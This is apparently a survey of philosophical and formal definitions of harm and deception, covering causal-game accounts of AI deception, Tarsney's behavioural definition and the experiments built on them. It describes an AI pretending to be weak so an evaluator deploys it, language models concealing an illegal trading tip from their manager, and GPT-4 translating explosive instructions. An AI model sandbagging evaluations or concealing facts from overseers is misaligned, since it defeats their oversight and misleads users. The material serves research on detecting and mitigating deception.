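The verdict in a case from Johansson and Risberg is harder to accept. A boy called Bamm-Bamm is recovering from a long illness. His mother doesn't want him to get well, so she gives him a drug that makes some of his symptoms permanent. He ends up as well off as he was before the drug, so by the historical baseline she has not harmed him. Zhou argues that the supposedly fatal objections to this baseline can be met, but a default of full health avoids this objection without further argument.

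### Suffering harm and causing it

Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, responds to cases like this by separating two questions that philosophers often run together: whether someone has suffered harm, and whether someone else harmed them. Her account answers only the first. If $W$ is a person's level of welfare, $T$ a neutral level and $C$ her level at an earlier time, she suffers harm if and only if

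$$W<T\quad\text{or}\quad W<C$$

The first condition covers a child born with a painful disorder, who has never been better off. The second covers a brilliant professor who takes a drug that lowers her IQ by a few points but leaves her very intelligent. Bamm-Bamm suffers harm because he is worse off than he was before he fell ill. Whether his mother harmed him depends on how the drug is related to his illness, which Unruh leaves to a separate theory.

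Beckers and colleagues divide the problem similarly, with one condition about the outcome and another about its cause. Unruh's two conditions amount to requiring that $W$ be below the higher of $T$ and $C$, so her account can also be used to set the default utility. Under her account, Robin's lack of golf clubs is a missed benefit, as long as his life is going reasonably well.

Unruh also takes time into account. When Alice steals Bob's money and Eve replaces it, Beckers and colleagues find no harm, because Bob ends up where he started. Unruh's account implies that Bob was harmed while the money was gone, if its loss lowered his welfare during that time. As a simple illustration, she suggests measuring such harms by multiplying the loss of welfare by how long it lasts. A fall in welfare from 100 to 50 for ten years would then be a harm of 500.

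Erik Carlson, Johansson and Risberg objected to Unruh's account in 2023 with a case about a pill. Cesar's welfare is 0 and will stay there unless he takes the pill, which raises it to 10 for a while and leaves it at 1 from then on. The account implies that he suffers harm when his welfare falls from 10 to 1, although nothing about the pill seems bad.

Unruh replies that Cesar suffers harm at that point but that the pill doesn't cause it, just as a painkiller doesn't cause the headache that comes back when it wears off. This sounds right, but the pill is a cause by the simplest test of causation, because without it there would have been no fall. Under the definition by Beckers and colleagues, the pill doesn't harm Cesar in a model with just two variables, whether he takes the pill and his final welfare, which is the result Unruh wants. The pill would harm him only if some alternative led to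 a better final outcome, and his final welfare is 1 if he takes it and 0 if he doesn't.

The same critics argue that the hybrid account can't explain why an assassin harms his victim, since a dead person has no level of welfare to be lower than before. Unruh suggests that death could be the loss of future benefits, which people only loosely call a harm. It could also make someone's life worse just before it ends, because a life with a future is better than one without. Or it could be on the list of bad conditions. The AI definitions avoid this difficulty by giving death a utility, usually 0, and leaving the modeller to justify the number.

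### Harm as a bad effect on well-being

Johansson and Risberg doubt that harm needs a comparison at all. On their account, to harm someone is to affect her well-being adversely. They don't define "adversely affect" further, but think people understand the phrase well enough from other subjects. A stock market crash, for example, can damage the economy even if another event would otherwise have damaged it just as much.

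They deny that this is circular, because a bad revision can adversely affect a poem even though nobody can harm a poem. They accept that their account is less informative than its rivals, and it gives a programmer nothing to calculate. They also suspect that no single principle explains every adverse effect, because some involve causation, some counterfactuals and others neither. If they are right, any single formula for harm will fail in some cases.

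One of their cases against the counterfactual comparative account doesn't affect causal models. Robin is in pain, and an essentially omniscient being therefore believes that he is. If the being had lacked this belief, Robin would not have been in pain, so the account implies that the belief harms him. In a structural causal model, the belief depends on the pain, and intervening to remove the belief leaves the pain unchanged, even though such a being could never actually be mistaken. Robin is just as badly off without the belief, so the model correctly implies that it does him no harm.

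Their objection to causal accounts is more abstract. Suppose that the firing of certain nerve fibres does not cause Batman's pain, but the pain exists in virtue of the firing, a relation philosophers call grounding. The firing harms Batman, but a definition that requires a cause would not count this as harm. Thieme (2026), in *The New Challenge of Preemption and Overdetermination*, also argues that grounding matters for harm and that no version of the counterfactual account handles it adequately. A modeller could write an equation in which the pain depends on the firing and calculate with it as usual, but the equation would not describe a causal relation.

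### Cases with no fact about what would have happened

Most objections to the counterfactual comparative account concern unusual cases. Wingårdh (2026), in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm*, argues that it also fails in most standard cases of harm, because it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the event nor true that the victim would not have been.

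Pitcovski and Peet (2022), in *Counterfactuals, indeterminacy, and value*, give the example of Ruth, who is driving towards a junction where she will toss a coin to decide which way to turn. One road probably leads to treasure, and the other to a gang who will enslave her. She dies before she reaches the junction. Nothing determines how the coin would have landed, so nothing determines whether she would have been better off alive.

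Pitcovski and Peet don't mind this result for Ruth, but they argue that physics could make nearly every case like hers. On the standard view, "if she had lived, she would have been happy" is true only if she is happy in every one of the possible worlds most like ours in which she lives. According to some interpretations of quantum mechanics, those worlds include a few in which a freak event damages her brain and leaves her in agony.

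Suppose that a woman dies at 20, and that the rest of her life would be worth 2, 4 or 6 in the ordinary worlds but $-10$ in a freak one. Depending on which world is used for comparison, her death could be anything from a loss of 6 to a gain of 10. According to this argument, a deterministic theory of physics would not remove the problem, because worlds with chancy laws are still possible, and a genocide in such a world should clearly count as harming its victims.

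Some philosophers avoid this by ignoring worlds where freak events happen, for example by asking what happens in most of the nearest worlds. This creates a different problem when the freak event actually happens. Suppose a sick man drinks poison, and a quantum fluctuation turns it into a cure. The rest of his life is worth 10, and it would have been worth 5 if he had not drunk it, so drinking benefited him. But if he had not drunk it, it would have been true that drinking would have killed him, leaving him with 0. Not drinking would therefore have benefited him as well.

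Pitcovski and Peet think the best response may be to reject the counterfactual comparative account, but they say no other available account explains the harm of death. We can use a threshold or a historical baseline to identify a broken nose as a harm without considering what would otherwise have happened. Unruh's version has the most trouble with death.

A structural causal model can replace the indeterminate answer with an average. Suppose the three ordinary futures of the woman who died at 20 are equally likely, and the freak one has a one-in-a-trillion chance. With survival as the default, the formula of Richens and colleagues gives her death an expected harm of about 4 and an expected benefit of about $10^{-11}$. If Ruth's two futures are worth 5 and $-5$, her death has an expected harm and an expected benefit of 2.5 each.

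A designer could use these figures to compare two actions, but they don't answer Wingårdh's objection. They give only the chance that a victim would have been better off, while the counterfactual comparative account requires that she *would* have been. A model without probabilities gives a definite answer only because its equations leave out everything that might have gone differently.

A causal model may also avoid the problem of the poison, depending on how it treats chance. On Pearl's approach, a hidden factor determines what the poison would do to this man, and that factor is the same whether or not he drinks it. Drinking is then better for him in both worlds, and not drinking would have harmed him. But if the fluctuation is truly random, no such factor exists. Beckers's method for models with real chance treats the two outcomes as independent, so in the world where the man doesn't drink,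 the poison would almost certainly have killed him. Not drinking then benefits him by almost 5, so the model has the same problem.

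## Deception as intended false belief in a causal game

An event can harm someone even if nobody intended it to, but on the traditional definition of deception, the deceiver must intend to cause a false belief and must not share it. The causal models of harm have variables for actions and outcomes but none for beliefs or intentions, so a definition of deception in the same framework has to either add them or define deception without them.

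In *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) say that one agent has an incentive to deceive another if its best policy affects what the other does purely by affecting what the other knows, and the other would act differently after seeing the truth. This definition is too broad. In one of their examples, an AI system earns its reward by reporting whether a diamond is in a vault, using coordinates too precise for the human operator to understand. The system gains nothing from the operator's confusion, but the definition implies that it has an incentive to deceive him.

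A year later the same researchers put belief and intention back into their definition of deception. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023) sketched the new definition in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*. Ward, Toni and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* and claimed that it "aligns with the philosophical and commonsense meaning of deception".

### The war game

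A structural causal game is a causal model in which some variables are agents' decisions and others are their payoffs. The modeller specifies how every variable except the decisions depends on the others. Each agent chooses a policy, which is a rule for what to do given what it observes, to maximise its expected payoff.

The main example has a signaller and a target. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the signaller knows which. It either defends its position or retreats. The target sees this and then attacks or holds back. The signaller gets 2 points if the target holds back, and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak. The target gets 1 point for attacking a weak signaller or holding back against a strong one.

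| Signaller's strength | Signaller | Target | Signaller's payoff | Target's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Defends | Holds back | 3 | 1 |
| Weak | Defends | Holds back | 2 | 0 |
| Weak | Retreats | Attacks | 1 | 1 |
| Weak | Retreats | Holds back | 3 | 0 |

An honest signaller would defend only when strong. The target would then attack whenever it saw a retreat, and the signaller would average $0.9\times3+0.1\times1=2.8$. By always defending, the signaller averages 2.9. The target learns nothing from seeing it defend, and does not attack because the signaller is probably strong. Neither side can do better by changing only its own policy, so these policies form a Nash equilibrium.

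### Belief, intention and deception

Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition was true, and would have acted differently if it had known the proposition was false. To check whether the target believes that the signaller is strong, we add an arrow to the model that lets the target see the signaller's strength. The target would then attack the signaller only if it was weak. In the actual game the target never attacks, just as if it had seen that the signaller was strong. It therefore believes that the signaller is strong, and this belief is false when the signaller is weak.

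An agent intends an outcome if the outcome explains its choice of policy, meaning that another policy would have served it at least as well if the outcome were guaranteed. If the target were guaranteed to hold back, the honest policy would give the signaller 3 points every time, more than the 2.9 it gets from always defending. The signaller therefore defends when weak in order to make the target hold back.

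A signaller $S$ deceives a target $T$ about a proposition $\phi$ if:

1. $S$ intentionally causes $T$'s decision;
2. $T$ believes $\phi$, and $\phi$ is false;
3. $S$ does not believe $\phi$.

When the signaller is weak, all three conditions hold for the proposition that it is strong. The third holds because the signaller defends whatever its strength. Its behaviour therefore doesn't depend on the proposition, so under the definition it has no belief either way, even though it can see that it is weak.

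The example is also a less typical case of deception than it looks. The target would hold back even if it saw nothing, because nine signallers in ten are strong. By always defending, the signaller stops the target from correcting a false belief rather than creating one. Chisholm and Feehan would count that as deception, but other philosophers disagree about such cases.

### Honest mistakes, side effects and failed attempts

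A definition of deception meets the error condition if it does not count honest mistakes as deception. Ward and colleagues illustrate this with a tennis umpire who sees the ball correctly 99% of the time. He thinks a ball was in, calls it in, and is wrong. He intended the player to act on the call, and the player now has a false belief. But he believed the call himself, so condition 3 fails.

Condition 1 excludes accidents. If one submarine honestly signals the position of a minefield but noise garbles the message, the other may steer into the mines. The sender wanted to influence the other's course, but not toward the mines. Condition 1 also excludes the system that reports on the diamond, because the operator's decision doesn't affect its reward.

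Failed attempts don't count as deception either, because condition 2 requires the target to believe something false. This follows the traditional definition, but it is a drawback for a safety test, since an AI system that tries but fails to fool its overseer does not count as deceptive.

A standard causal game can't represent some failed attempts to deceive, because it assumes all the agents share a correct model of the situation. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, describe an AI system that wants its evaluator to deploy it. The system thinks the evaluator is looking for dangerous abilities and knows only what the system reveals. In fact, the evaluator can already see the system's abilities and is testing its honesty. A highly capable system therefore pretends to be weak, and the evaluator refuses to deploy it. Foxabbott and colleagues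 represent this by giving each agent its own model of the game, which includes its beliefs about the other agents' models. This extension could be used to distinguish trying to deceive from succeeding, though they don't offer a new definition of deception.

### Formal accounts of intention

The account of intention comes from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. In the notation of policies, an agent following policy $\pi$ intends to affect a set of variables $Y$ if some alternative policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

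$$E_{\pi}[U]\;\le\;E_{\hat\pi}[U_{Y=Y_\pi}]$$

and no smaller set of variables does. The left side is the agent's expected utility from what it does. The right side is its expected utility from the alternative when $Y$ keeps the values it would have had under $\pi$.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner explain the need for a *set* of variables with a case about Louis, who plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch. If Louis wants only Rufus dead, he would have no reason to plant the bomb if Rufus were certain to die anyway, so he intends Rufus's death and not Sibella's. If he wants both dead, he would still have a reason to plant it if only one of the deaths were guaranteed. He would lose that reason only if both were guaranteed, so the definition considers the two deaths as a set and counts each as intended.

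The result also depends on which alternatives the action is compared with. Daniel can fund a programme that supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, or one that supports 2 schools and 5 clinics. He values each school or clinic at 1, and either programme costs him 1. He picks the first, for a net value of 8. If the 5 schools were guaranteed whichever he chose, the second programme would be worth 9 and he would switch to it, so compared with that programme he intends only to help schools. Compared with doing nothing, he intends to help both, which is the natural answer. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore let the modeller choose the alternatives, often a default such as doing nothing.

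This brings back a difficulty from the debate about harm. In the war game, the signaller intends the target to hold back when the alternative is the honest policy. If the only alternative were always to retreat, that policy would be worth 2.1 even if the target were guaranteed to hold back, which is still less than 2.9. The signaller would then not count as intending the target's decision or as deceiving the target.

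Intending to affect a variable is different from intending a particular outcome. A surgeon who performs a risky operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, she did not intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner propose that an agent intends the best outcome its action might have. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found two faults in this definition. Suppose a video app earns the most when its user falls asleep with the app running, but the app can't cause this. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the app intends this outcome, and that it does not intend the ordinary viewing it gets by showing addictive videos.

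Their replacement holds an outcome fixed only in the circumstances where the agent's choice was meant to produce it. In the war game, it implies that only a weak signaller intentionally causes the target to hold back, because a strong one would have got the same result honestly. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* already defined deception in terms of what an agent "intentionally causes".

The replacement gives the wrong answer in some cases of preemption. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent never intentionally causes an outcome that would have been the same whatever it did. Suppose Alice and Eve are partners in a fraud. Alice tells Bob the lie that gets him to pay, and both women know that Eve would have told him the same lie if Alice had said nothing. If Alice's only options are to lie or say nothing, Bob pays either way, so by the definition she doesn't intentionally cause his payment and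 hasn't deceived him. Halpern's definition of causation was designed for cases like this and would count her lie as a cause, but the definition of intention is stricter.

### The graphical criterion

The main technical result of *Honesty Is the Best Policy* is a way to tell from the diagram of a game whether deception is possible. The definition of deception implies that the diagram must contain a path of arrows from the deceiver's decision, through the target's decision, to the deceiver's payoff. It also implies that the target must not directly observe whether the proposition is true, because an agent has no false beliefs about what it observes.

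The first requirement comes from the condition on intention. If no path leads from an agent's decision to an outcome, the agent can't affect it. If no path leads from the outcome to the agent's payoff, guaranteeing the outcome would not change which policy the agent prefers. Ward and colleagues later proved this for models with one decision. They also proved a converse, that any diagram with both paths has some equations under which the agent intends the outcome.

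If the diagram is correct, the lack of a path therefore rules out deception, whatever the numbers in the model, but the presence of one shows only that deception could occur. Nearly every chatbot trained on people's ratings has such a path, because its output affects the ratings and the ratings are its reward. For these systems, the criterion is more useful for changing the training than for detecting deception.

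One way to discourage deception is to train the agent on a path-specific objective, which leaves out any reward it would gain by influencing the target. In the war game, this means training the signaller as if its action had no effect on whether the target attacks. The signaller then has no reason to bluff, so it defends when strong and retreats when weak.

### Experiments

Ward and colleagues reported in 2023 that their graphical results could be used to reduce deception in both reinforcement-learning agents and language models. The language models had the goal of getting a good rating for truthfulness, and a falsehood that fooled the evaluator would be rated as highly as the truth.

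*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) compared path-specific objectives with a method called shielding, which starts from a policy the designers know to be honest. Whenever training finds a policy with a higher payoff, a program checks the three conditions in every possible state of the game and accepts the new policy only if it finds no deception.

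They used the war game and a betting game. In the betting game, the target bets on a number (0, 1 or 2) that only the signaller can see. The signaller usually profits when the target bets correctly, but one time in ten it would profit more from a particular wrong bet. Even a dishonest signaller tells the truth 90% of the time, so the target does best to trust the signal.

| Method | War game | Betting game |
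|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | Deceptive | Deceptive |
| Path-specific objective | Best honest policy | Not deceptive, but learns nothing useful |
| Shielding | Best honest policy | Best honest policy |

The path-specific objective fails in the betting game because the signaller can earn points only by influencing the target. Removing that influence prevents the signaller from lying, but also from helping. Any system meant to teach or advise people would have the same problem.

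Shielding avoids this, but only in very small games. Each game lasts one round, the target's policy never changes, and the program has to check every state. Sahbane and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* tested the definition of intention on larger systems, using a version that requires no knowledge of the system's goals. Under this version, a system intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome changes what the system does. The two versions agree when the system always finds the best policy and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

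One test used agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the far right of the level. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of one agent, it ignored the coin and kept running right, so it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in varied places changed course to collect it.

The results for GPT-4 were less clear. When asked whether someone having a heart attack should chew aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, which suggests that it had intended to get the user to seek help. GPT-4 also translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

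Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that naming it led the model to give more weight to avoiding harm. Either explanation would illustrate a general problem with the test. The experimenters guaranteed an outcome by adding a sentence to the prompt, but an added sentence can change a model's answer for many reasons besides the guarantee.

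### Does acting on a claim amount to believing it?

Philosophers distinguish believing a claim from accepting it, which means acting as though one knew it was true. Ward and colleagues treat the two as the same. They argue that acceptance is what matters between agents with reasons to influence each other's behaviour, and that focusing on it avoids disputes about whether machines have minds.

The drawback is that what an agent "believes" depends on what is at stake as well as on how likely it thinks the claim is. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 30% chance of rain. An umbrella is worth $20 to her if it rains and nothing otherwise, so she won't pay $10 for one. The shopkeeper cuts the price to $5 to get the sale, and she buys one. She would also have bought it at that price if she had known it would rain, but not if she had known it would stay dry, so under the definition she now believes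 that it will rain, though she still thinks the chance is 30%.

If it stays dry, her belief was false. The shopkeeper would have cut the price whatever the weather, so he does not believe that it will rain, and he intentionally caused her to buy. All three conditions hold, so the definition implies that he deceived her about the weather by holding a sale. Yet she still thinks the chance of rain is 30%, and nobody has misled her.

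Ward and colleagues acknowledge that treating belief as all or nothing may make the measure less precise than a continuous one. The umbrella case suggests it can also make the verdict wrong. A definition based on the probability the customer assigns to rain would avoid the mistake, because the sale doesn't change that probability.

The definition gets the customer wrong because it tests for belief with a single decision, not simply because it relies on behaviour. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps to predict what the system does. Someone who watched the customer at several prices would predict her best by supposing that she thinks rain is unlikely, so Dennett's view gives the right answer here. Other philosophers think a belief also requires some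 internal structure that represents what the agent believes, and no test of behaviour alone would satisfy them.

Some false beliefs also make no difference to what anyone does. Suppose a nurse tells a dying man that his son survived the crash, knowing that the son died. If the man would act the same either way, then under the definition he has no belief about his son, and so the nurse has not deceived him, even though she has told an ordinary lie. Ward and colleagues concede that behaviour may not reveal what an agent believes.

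### Misleading truths, concealment and indifference to truth

The definition handles misleading truths well because its conditions don't mention statements. Suppose Mary tells her boyfriend that her ex has been ill, but leaves out that she went on a date with him last night. She intends her boyfriend to act as though she hadn't seen her ex, and he does, while she knows that she had. The definition therefore counts this as deception, even though everything she said was true.

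Concealment is harder to define. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* includes an example in which an AI system in a nuclear command centre can deliver or withhold an intelligence report it has not read. The system's goal is to prevent a launch. If an attack seems unlikely beforehand, the human commander won't launch without the report, so the system withholds it. Ward and colleagues suggested in 2022 that a definition based on honesty would exclude this case, since the system has not seen what it is hiding.

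The three conditions still seem to cover this case. If the report does warn of an attack, the commander is acting as though no attack were coming, and the system withheld the report to produce that decision. The system would have had no reason to act differently if it had known what the report contained, so it has no belief about the attack. Philosophers disagree about whether the system has deceived the commander or only kept him ignorant.

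People who don't care whether what they say is true also count as deceivers if it turns out to be false. This matches the version of the traditional definition that covers Michael, who assured Gertrude that the bridge was safe without having any idea whether it was. But the causal-game definition also counts some sincere people as deceivers. Suppose a car dealer honestly but wrongly thinks a car is sound, and would have said so anyway to get his commission. Because his behaviour doesn't depend on the car's condition, the definition implies that he has no belief about it and has deceived the buyer, when in fact he made an honest mistake.

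The definition therefore meets the error condition for the umpire, who would have called the ball differently if he had seen it properly, but not for the dealer. This matters for a language model that has learned to give whatever answers its evaluators like. It may give the same false answer whether or not it has internal information that the answer is false, and only evidence from inside the model could distinguish the two cases.

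### Later use of the definition

In *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) adopt the definition for a system of safety levels for deception research. They value it because researchers can test it without access to a system's internal states, and because it covers omissions and misleading truths as well as lies. Baumgaertner works in a department of politics and philosophy.

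They also change it by assessing intent at the level of design, so that an outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's structure. This moves the intention from the machine to its developers. They argue that hard cases such as wilful ignorance disappear for algorithms, because the developer decides what the algorithm treats as true. That may hold for a hand-written character in a game, but developers don't write down what a large language model treats as true.

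Other researchers have kept less of the definition. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) cites it but makes no assumptions about what models believe, and *AI Deception* (2025) defines deception by its effects and does not require intention.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, keeps the requirement of intent and tests something close to condition 1. Two open-weight models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, play a trading system that has used an illegal tip. Their manager, Amy, asks whether they had inside information, and Shkolnikov varies whether she already knows. If a model denies the tip in order to mislead her, it should be less inclined to deny it when she can't be misled.

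That is what happened, though the size of the effect depended on how he framed the question. On average, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen when Amy didn't know. The differences were 59 and 25 points with positively framed questions, but only 8 and 1 with negatively framed ones.

A second test gave less support to the idea that the models were pursuing a goal. With positively framed questions, telling Gemma to maximise returns raised its preference for concealment by 12 points when concealment protected the profits, and by 3 points when concealment lost them. For Qwen the figures were 9 and 4. An agent that concealed the tip for profit should have become more willing to confess when concealment lost the profits. Shkolnikov treats this result as exploratory because his checks suggested that the models had not properly taken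 in the possible gains and losses.

He also measured each model's preference before it produced an answer, because language models pick their words partly at random. In a separate test on factual records, about one answer in five was false under sampling settings that allowed false answers, and a false answer could appear even when the model preferred the true one. The definition of intention requires evidence about a model's policy, and a single false answer is therefore weak evidence.

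Shkolnikov does not think such experiments show that a model has a deceptive goal of its own, since the goal may come from the prompt or the training data. On Ward and colleagues' account, the origin of the goal doesn't matter. When they instructed GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana", it hinted at the fruit, but it gave no hints in another run where the user's first message already mentioned a banana. They concluded that GPT-4 intended to make the user say the word, even though they had given it that goal.

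## Deceptive and manipulative statements defined by their effect on people

It is hard to find out what a language model intends, or whether it intends anything. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024; published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney argues that standards for AI speech should not depend on the model's intentions. He defines deceptive and manipulative statements by their effects on the people who hear or read them. This behavioural definition does not refer to belief-like or desire-like states in the deceiver.

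### Why AI should meet a stricter standard

People tolerate a lot of mild deception from each other. A lawyer may say she is confident of an acquittal when she isn't. A car manufacturer may advertise a safety award without mentioning that a rival's car won one from a more credible organisation. Tarsney thinks the damage is manageable because people expect this behaviour and allow for it, and because humans are similar enough in intelligence that nobody can exploit others too much with carefully chosen truths.

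Tarsney doubts that either protection will work against AI. A language model can write a different message for each of millions of people, or pose as a crowd on social media. Future systems may also be much better than people at misleading without saying anything false. People may come to trust them completely. Tarsney relies so heavily on his navigation app that it could easily send him past particular restaurants. Rival persuaders won't necessarily cancel each other out either, since one party might gain an advantage in an election by getting a better system a few months early.

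Later work supports the argument about scale better than the one about superhuman skill. McKenna (2025), in *Sophistry on steroids?*, notes that AI seems to be roughly as persuasive as humans in many contexts, and worries mainly that a few powerful actors will dominate the arguments people use to discuss politics and morality. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that current models can talk people into conspiracy theories, so ordinary persuasiveness can do harm too.

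Current models make false statements as well as misleading true ones. In the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI persuaders made false statements in 51% of conversations and misleading but technically true ones in 37%. A ban on falsehoods would still permit the misleading true statements.

### The two definitions

Both definitions rely on what Tarsney calls semi-ideal conditions. A person is in these conditions if she has enough time to think about a question and all the relevant information available to humanity as a whole, for example on the public internet.

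- A statement is *deceptive* on a question if it tends to push the hearer's beliefs further from the ones she would endorse in semi-ideal conditions.
- A statement is *manipulative* with respect to a choice if it tends to push her behaviour further from what she would endorse in those conditions.

To "endorse" something here means to judge it appropriate for the person's actual situation. If she had all the facts, she would not need to look anything up, but she could still agree that her less informed self should do so before choosing.

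The conditions are only semi-ideal because Tarsney does not assume that the person reasons well or draws the right conclusions. He wants researchers to be able to put real people in roughly these conditions and see what they come to think. A standard of perfect rationality would require someone, in practice the developers or regulators, to decide what is rational. He also rejects truth as the standard, because it could allow an AI system to hide evidence of vaccine side effects to keep people believing, correctly, that vaccines are generally safe.

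To apply the first definition to the car advertisement, suppose a buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that the advertised car is safer than its rival. After hearing about the award, she raises this to 70%. If she knew about both awards and had time to think, she would say 30%. The advertisement has widened the gap between her belief and her informed belief from 20 percentage points to 40, so it is deceptive even though every word is true.

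The advertisement is also manipulative if it makes her choose the advertised car even though, with full information, she would think the rival a better choice. If she would prefer the advertised car anyway because it has more room, the advertisement deceives her about safety without manipulating her choice.

For questions with more than two answers, Tarsney suggests a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, such as Kullback–Leibler divergence. With two answers, an informed probability $q$ and an actual probability $p$, this is

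$$D(q\,\|\,p)=q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

Whether a statement counts as deceptive can depend on how the gap between someone's actual and informed confidence is measured. Suppose a statement raises her confidence from 80% to 99%, when her informed confidence would be 90%. Measured by subtraction, the gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 9. But the Kullback–Leibler divergence rises from about 0.04 to 0.14, because it increases sharply when someone is nearly certain without enough evidence. A regulator would therefore clear the statement under the first measure but call it deceptive under the second.

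### Leaving out the speaker's mind

Neither definition mentions what the speaker believes or wants. Tarsney leaves this out partly because philosophers disagree about whether AI systems have mental states, and because particular states would be hard to identify even if the systems had them. But he mainly cares about the effects. A system that can persuade voters to support an authoritarian, or persuade its operators to connect it to other computers, is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head". He adds that mental states might still help predict the danger, since a system that intends to deceive may do so in a wider range of circumstances.

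Sincere mistakes can therefore count as deceptive statements under Tarsney's definition. Suppose a university website lists a philosophy talk on Friday, but Steffi misreads it and tells Paul that there is no talk. Paul had thought a talk fairly likely and now thinks it very unlikely. If he had seen the website, he would have been nearly certain that there was one. Steffi's statement meets the definition, and so would the same statement from a chatbot that had misread the page. Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, objects that such cases are errors rather than deception, but grants that Tarsney is defining deceptive *statements* and not deception itself.

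Suppose instead that the person giving the talk has just cancelled by email, the website is out of date, and only the department's AI assistant has read the email. It truthfully tells Paul that the talk is off. The public information indicates that the talk will go ahead, so the assistant has moved Paul away from the belief he would endorse in semi-ideal conditions. Under a literal reading of the definition, this true and helpful statement is deceptive. Tarsney could fix this by treating any information that the speaker of a statement can access as available. That would bring a fact about the speaker back into the definition, but the fact would concern its information, not its mind.

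A definition that measures beliefs by degree correctly classifies two cases that the causal-game definition gets wrong. It finds that the umbrella sale deceives nobody about the weather and that the nurse who lies to the dying man about his son does deceive him.

The definition covers only statements, so it doesn't apply to the AI system that withholds an intelligence report from a commander. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), which sets out rules for judging the answers of language models, counts withholding as deceptive if there is evidence of an attempt to create or preserve a false impression. It doesn't count ordinary factual errors as deceptive. Both rules depend on evidence about what the model was trying to do, and Tarsney wants a definition that doesn't need such evidence.

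Like Richens and colleagues' measure of harm, Tarsney's definition of manipulation compares what happened with a default. It compares the option a person chooses with the one she would have chosen if the speaker had not intervened, so it has the same problem with preemption. Suppose a thousand automated accounts urge a man to buy a worthless investment, and any one of them would have been enough to persuade him. He would still have bought it if any one message had been missing, so by this comparison no single message makes his choice worse. Tarsney could reply that each message still *tends* to do so, because it would usually have this effect if it were the only one. That reading seems right, but his account of the comparison doesn't include it, even though large numbers of similar messages are what he is worried about.

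### Safeguards

Researchers could apply the definitions by running an experiment that records what people believe at first, what they believe after reading an AI system's output, and what they endorse after studying the question at length. Tarsney thinks this is unrealistic on a large scale because testing one model would take thousands of hours of human work, and companies and campaigns can cheaply make new variants of it.

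He proposes automating most of the job with "defensive systems", AI systems that would assess other systems' statements and add context to them. For example, a note under the car advertisement might mention the rival's award. The definition treats a statement as misleading when people end up far from their informed beliefs, so supplying the missing information directly remedies the problem by bringing the reader closer to semi-ideal conditions. Defensive systems could also track which models and organisations regularly mislead people.

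Developers could train an AI to write these notes by rewarding those that lead readers to the beliefs and choices that other people reached after long study. They would need to run the expensive experiment only once for each generation of AI. Human evaluators could instead investigate the statements and score how helpful the notes were.

The second safeguard is "extreme transparency". Some laws already require AI-generated content to carry a label. Tarsney would add three requirements:

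- the exact version of the model, so that readers and defensive systems can check its record;
- the prompt, which would reveal whether someone had asked it to mislead;
- the full original output, in case someone has quoted it selectively.

Readers could get all this information by scanning a code. It would help them judge how far to trust a statement, so it would also bring them closer to semi-ideal conditions. Tarsney thinks companies' own records of what their models produce would be a better basis for enforcement than watermarks, which are hard to embed in short texts. He admits that enforcement would be much harder if powerful models were widely available rather than held by a few companies.

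He calls the approach "minimal paternalism". Advertisers and politicians could still publish one-sided AI content, but they couldn't stop readers from seeing the other side. If the law required the notes, he would want strong assurance of political neutrality, for example by training the system on feedback from a random sample of the population. He also considers voluntary industry standards and a browser plugin.

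Tarsney expects defensive systems to have some advantage even over more capable deceivers, because it is easier to lead someone towards what she would believe on reflection than away from it, and because a truthful system has no lies to keep consistent. He accepts that the advantage is limited and that a dangerous system might need to deceive people only once or twice.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tests a similar tool, an interface that points out an AI system's manipulative tactics to the user. Labelling a tactic is useful if the harm comes from influence that people don't notice. But on Tarsney's account, a user might recognise the tactic and still lack the facts she needs.

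### Who decides what is relevant?

Tarsney's definition still requires some of the controversial judgments he hopes to avoid, because whoever designs the experiment or the annotating system has to decide what counts as "relevant information". One of his examples is a news channel that reports a long series of real crimes by members of one group, giving the impression that the group is unusually criminal. Overall crime rates are clearly relevant. It is less clear whether the context should include rates adjusted for age and income, and people who disagree about the politics will often disagree about that too.

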